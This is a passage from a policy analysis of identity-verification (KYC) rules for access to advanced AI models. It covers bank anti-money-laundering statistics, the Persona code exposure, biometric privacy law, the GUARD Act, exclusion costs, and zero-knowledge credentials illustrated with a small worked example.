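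The last two premises are that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement serves the public. Cato expects labs that fear penalties to report every borderline case to understaffed agencies. Those agencies might then pursue American start-ups, which are easier to reach than foreign gangs. Most of this objection applies to a broad rule. If a narrower rule covered 10,000 vetted customers who generated 50 reports a month, a small team could read them all.

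Cato accepts checks on partners who get early access, so its position is closer to that of supporters of a narrow rule than its general tone suggests. Its evidence that identifying customers does little to help enforcement comes from banking.

### What bank KYC costs and what it catches

Cato says that in a single year US financial institutions spent $59 billion on compliance and filed 28 million reports, which led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. The figures come from another Cato publication, *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026).

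The $59 billion is an estimate from a 2023 study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance products to banks. The number of reports is an official figure from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Of those reports, 21.5 million were currency transaction reports, the automatic reports on large cash transactions. Another 1.8 million were foreign account reports, which account holders file themselves. Only 4.8 million, about one in six, were suspicious activity reports.

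The figure of 275 investigations is Cato's own estimate. The IRS had not published its total for 2025, so Anthony used an average of earlier years, 2,631 investigations. FinCEN says 11.7 percent of IRS criminal investigations began with a bank report or similar filing, which would be about 308. Of those, 89.3 percent began with a suspicious activity report, which gives 275. If that is how Anthony reached the number, Anthony compared reports of every kind with investigations that began with only one kind. The difference is small and would not change Cato's broader point.

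The more serious omission is that the IRS is only one of many users of the reports. FinCEN counts 464 agencies with access to its search tool, and more than 63.9 million searches in the year. The FBI arrested 5,957 people whose cases were linked to the reports. The reports also help with investigations that began in other ways. According to the IRS (2026), its investigators searched the data in 94 percent of their cases, and almost 89 percent of investigations had a filing on the main suspect. An older survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that over 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used the reports between 2015 and 2018 (*Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act*).

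These figures have weaknesses too. A suspect can have a cash report on file that contributed nothing to the case. Anthony argues that if the reports mostly help after investigators have noticed a crime, the government could get a warrant for the bank's records instead. Anthony adds that even if the reports had prompted all 5,957 FBI arrests, their success rate would be 0.02 percent. But one case can draw on hundreds of reports. The 37 prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards used 16,172 reports, an average of about 437 each.

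None of these counts measures deterrence. They leave out the drug dealer who keeps cash in a warehouse because banks ask questions, and the fee that a professional launderer charges for the added risk. In 2020 Congress ordered annual statistics on how often the reports lead to investigations, arrests and convictions. Anthony (2026) told a House subcommittee that more than five years later, the government still had not published the full set.

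The harshest scholarly estimate, in Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that anti-money-laundering rules reduce criminal finances by less than 0.1 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the calculation: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol calls these figures broad-brush, and the estimate measures money intercepted, not crimes prevented. Judge and Kashyap, in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), more cautiously find the system complicated, expensive and seemingly far from effective. They say its effectiveness is hard to measure, and they propose improving the system rather than abolishing it.

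An AI rule that copied banks' automatic cash reports would probably repeat the worst results of the banking rules. A rule that identified a few customers and reported only real suspicions would resemble the part of the bank system that starts most of the IRS cases Cato counts.

Bank rules have also spread well beyond their original purpose. Anthony notes that the $10,000 cash threshold dates from 1945, when it was worth about $180,000 in today's money. Inflation has since brought in transactions of ever lower real value without a vote in Congress. In 2025 FinCEN lowered the threshold to $200 in some areas near the Mexican border. One small business there expected its reports to rise from nine a week to 50,000. After courts in Texas and California blocked the order, FinCEN reissued it with a $1,000 threshold over a much larger area. An AI rule that starts with a few very capable models could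 expand in the same way, especially if officials could lower the threshold on their own.

### Passports and faces held by outside companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona for identity checks, so a security failure at Persona could affect customers of both. On February 16, 2026, three researchers reported that anyone could read Persona's code on a website with "gov" in its address. Some news outlets, including the Swedish business site Dagens PS, later called the exposure a security breach.

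The exposed material was code for the part of Persona's service that runs in a user's browser. Browsers normally receive this code in a compressed form that is hard to read, but an engineer had left files on a test site that restored the original text. The researchers describe 2,456 exposed source files, but no exposed passports or selfies. *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), Persona's own account, says the site held no customer data, passwords or secret keys. Persona took the site offline 24 minutes after its security team heard about the report.

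The code did show that Persona's software can run 269 kinds of check, including searches for bad publicity and comparisons of faces with those of politicians. The software can also help banks send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN. Readers reasonably wondered which of these checks applied to them when they used ChatGPT.

Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said in emails published in *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026) that the code covers every feature Persona sells and that each customer uses only some. He said that OpenAI's watchlist service compares a person's name, birth date and country with public sanctions lists, keeps nothing, and sends no OpenAI data to FinCEN. The researchers could not verify this. Public certificate records suggest that the service had been running since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI told users about identity checks.

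Persona then hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine its code for three engineering weeks. Song reports in *An independent code review of Persona's data practices* (2026) that the firm found no evidence against Persona's main claims and confirmed that the software limits storage of biometric data to three years. Persona's customers choose a period within that limit. Song acknowledges that the reviewers saw no customer data and that a company determined to deceive them could hide things outside the code.

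In 2025, hackers stole the government identity documents of more than 70,000 users of the chat service Discord through a customer-support contractor, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). The victims can't change their face or date of birth as they could a stolen password.

Biometric law gives users some protection. Illinois lets people sue a company that collects their facial geometry without written consent or without telling them how long it will keep the data. Damages start at $1,000 per person for a negligent violation, so a mistake in the notice to 100,000 Illinois users could cost $100 million. Dagens PS raises this law as a possible problem for Anthropic, which had not disclosed specific storage periods, but says the question is untested.

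In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats biometric data used to identify someone as a special category. A company usually needs the person's explicit and freely given consent to use it, and consent may not be free if refusing means losing an account. An American KYC law wouldn't solve this, because the GDPR recognises legal duties only if they come from EU law or the law of a member state. A supplier could reduce the problem by offering a check without face matching. Dagens PS warns that sending European and Indian users' biometric data to American servers could break privacy law in both places.

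### Asking questions without giving a name

A journalist investigating a spyware company may ask a chatbot how the company's software gets into phones. Cato expects many security researchers, academics and journalists to stop asking such questions if they know a lab is storing them for possible government review. Others would switch to foreign or open-weight models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, makes a related argument about a different bill, the SCREEN Act. The bill would make some websites check the ages of people who use virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. In a letter to a Senate committee, EFF (2026) said these networks help protect journalists and activists.

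The GUARD Act, which aims to protect children from harmful chatbots, has brought this dispute to Congress. Its supporters have serious reasons. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children, and described several suicides.

The broad version of the bill would have required everyone, including adults, to have an account to use a chatbot, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*. Companies would have frozen existing accounts until the owner supplied verifiable proof of age, such as a government document. The bill would have let companies collect only the data they needed, barred them from selling or sharing it, and required them to delete it once it was no longer reasonably necessary. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill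 22–0 on April 30.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the GUARD Act could require age checks even for search engines that use AI, and make adults give up their privacy to protect children. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* raised similar objections, citing the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The sponsors have since narrowed the bill to AI companions, meaning chatbots that draw out emotional disclosures or present a lasting character. EFF welcomed the change but finds the new definition unclear in borderline cases. Companies could use a wider range of evidence, such as financial records or an age-verified app-store account, but EFF notes that all of it is still tied to a real identity (*Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain*, republished by Techdirt, 2026).

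Courts may treat identity checks differently depending on what they restrict. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. A rule for general chatbots would be harder to defend, because most of what they produce is lawful for people of any age. The First Amendment limits only the government, so it gives users no claim against a company that decides to check their identity.

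KYC takes away more anonymity from each person it covers than an age check does. An age-checking firm can delete the document once it has checked the person's age, but a KYC supplier has to keep a record of the customer to recognise a banned user or help investigators. But a KYC rule limited to the most dangerous abilities would affect a journalist who wants to reproduce an attack in full, not one asking ordinary questions.

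### Who pays and who gets shut out

EFF argues that the GUARD Act would strengthen large AI companies and crush small developers. A large supplier can spread the cost of software and trained staff over many more customers. Banking gives some idea of where the money goes. At 11 banks that GAO studied, checking customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of compliance costs in 2018 and reporting for another 28 percent. An AI rule would copy both duties.

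Some honest people can't pass an identity check. EFF points out that millions of Americans have no current government document, no account at a major bank, or no stable access to digital identity systems. They include people who have recently moved, left prison or lost their papers in a fire.

Suppliers may also refuse whole groups because checking them costs too much. Anthony says some banks left towns near the Mexican border because customers there made more international payments, which are expensive to monitor. An AI company could decide that customers in a small African country bring in too little revenue to justify learning to check its identity cards. OpenAI already can't approve people in some places for its Daybreak programme.

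Screening against watchlists also causes mistaken refusals. Song told the researchers that more than 99 percent of matches are false, because many people share a name and birth date with someone on a list. In finance, one company after another often blocks the same innocent person. A shared AI blacklist could have the same effect, since every supplier would repeat the first one's mistake. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026) reports that the bill's broad version had no clear process for adults whom a system had wrongly labelled as children.

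Choosing who gets the strongest models also affects competition between AI developers' customers. If one telephone company can use a restricted model to search its network for flaws and its rival can't, the first gains an unearned advantage. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, call this market gatekeeping. They want public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and who writes the rules. Comcast would probably qualify under their proposal, which favours organisations that provide critical services, but smaller applicants would also benefit from knowing the criteria.

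### Remedies and their limits

| Objection | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers ordinary users | Check only people who want an ability above a high threshold | Officials could lower the threshold later |
| Stored documents attract thieves | Delete images within days and keep only the result | Logs of sensitive security work still need protection |
| Honest people get refused | Written reasons and an independent appeal with a deadline | Some work is too urgent to wait for an appeal |
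| Small suppliers can't afford the checks | A shared verification service | One service would hold more people's data |
| Some people have no accepted document | An employer, university or professional body vouches for them | People who work alone may have nobody to ask |
| Users lose their anonymity | A credential that proves one fact | The owner can lend it |

Deleting identity documents sooner greatly reduces how many a thief could steal at once. If a company checks 10,000 people a month and keeps their documents for three years, a thief could steal 360,000 of them. If it deletes them after a month, the thief would get about 10,000. The company could still keep a name for investigators, or a coded version of the document number to detect when somebody uses the same passport twice.

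### How a credential can prove one fact

A privacy-preserving credential would let a user prove, for example, that they are a licensed security tester without giving their name. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) calls the idea "identity without attribution". It could work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a professional body, checks the tester's documents once.
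2. The issuer puts the facts into a digital file and signs it with a secret key, so that nobody else can forge or alter it. The tester keeps the file on a phone, together with a secret number that never leaves the device.
3. When the tester applies for access, the AI supplier asks whether they hold a current licence. It includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The phone calculates a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the supplier that the phone holds a file from that issuer, and that the file contains a current licence, but reveals nothing else in it.
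5. The supplier checks the proof with the issuer's public key. It doesn't have to contact the issuer, which therefore never learns where the tester applied.
6. The phone also produces a code that is always the same for this supplier but different for every other. The supplier can use it to recognise somebody it has banned, but two suppliers can't compare codes to follow a person between services.

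You can prove that you know a secret without revealing any of it, and the arithmetic is fairly simple. When the powers of 2 are divided by 23, the remainders repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can go back to 0 whenever they reach 11.

Suppose the phone's secret is 7. Its public number is 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23. To prove it knows the secret, the phone picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2^4 = 16. The supplier replies with a random challenge, say 3. The phone answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which becomes 3 after taking away 11 twice.

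The supplier now calculates 2^3 = 8 from the phone's answer, and 16 × 13^3 = 35,152 from the numbers it received earlier, which also leaves a remainder of 8. The two results match, so the supplier accepts the proof. A phone without the secret could prepare a matching answer only by guessing the challenge in advance. The supplier can't work out the secret 7, because the random 4 hides it. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find the secret by trying every possibility, and they combine such proofs to cover the facts in a signed file.

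These credentials suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is over 18 or holds a licence. If the US government had issued one to citizens and permanent residents, Anthropic could have used it in June to check immigration status without collecting anyone's papers. But a credential doesn't show what the user plans to do, and it is only as reliable as the issuer's original check. People without documents would still have trouble getting one. A user's payment card, internet address or prompts could also reveal the name that the credential hides.

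Investigations would also be harder. If a tester used the model to attack a hospital, the supplier could ban the tester's code but couldn't tell the police who was behind it. The system could let the issuer reveal the name under a court order, but then users would have to trust the issuer and the court.

The mathematics also cannot stop an owner from lending the credential. The phone can require a fingerprint before each proof, which makes a stolen phone less useful, but a willing owner can supply the fingerprint and pass the model's answers to someone else. The supplier could limit each credential to one active session and watch for more use than one person could generate, but it would probably not notice a tester who lends the credential to one friend for an evening.
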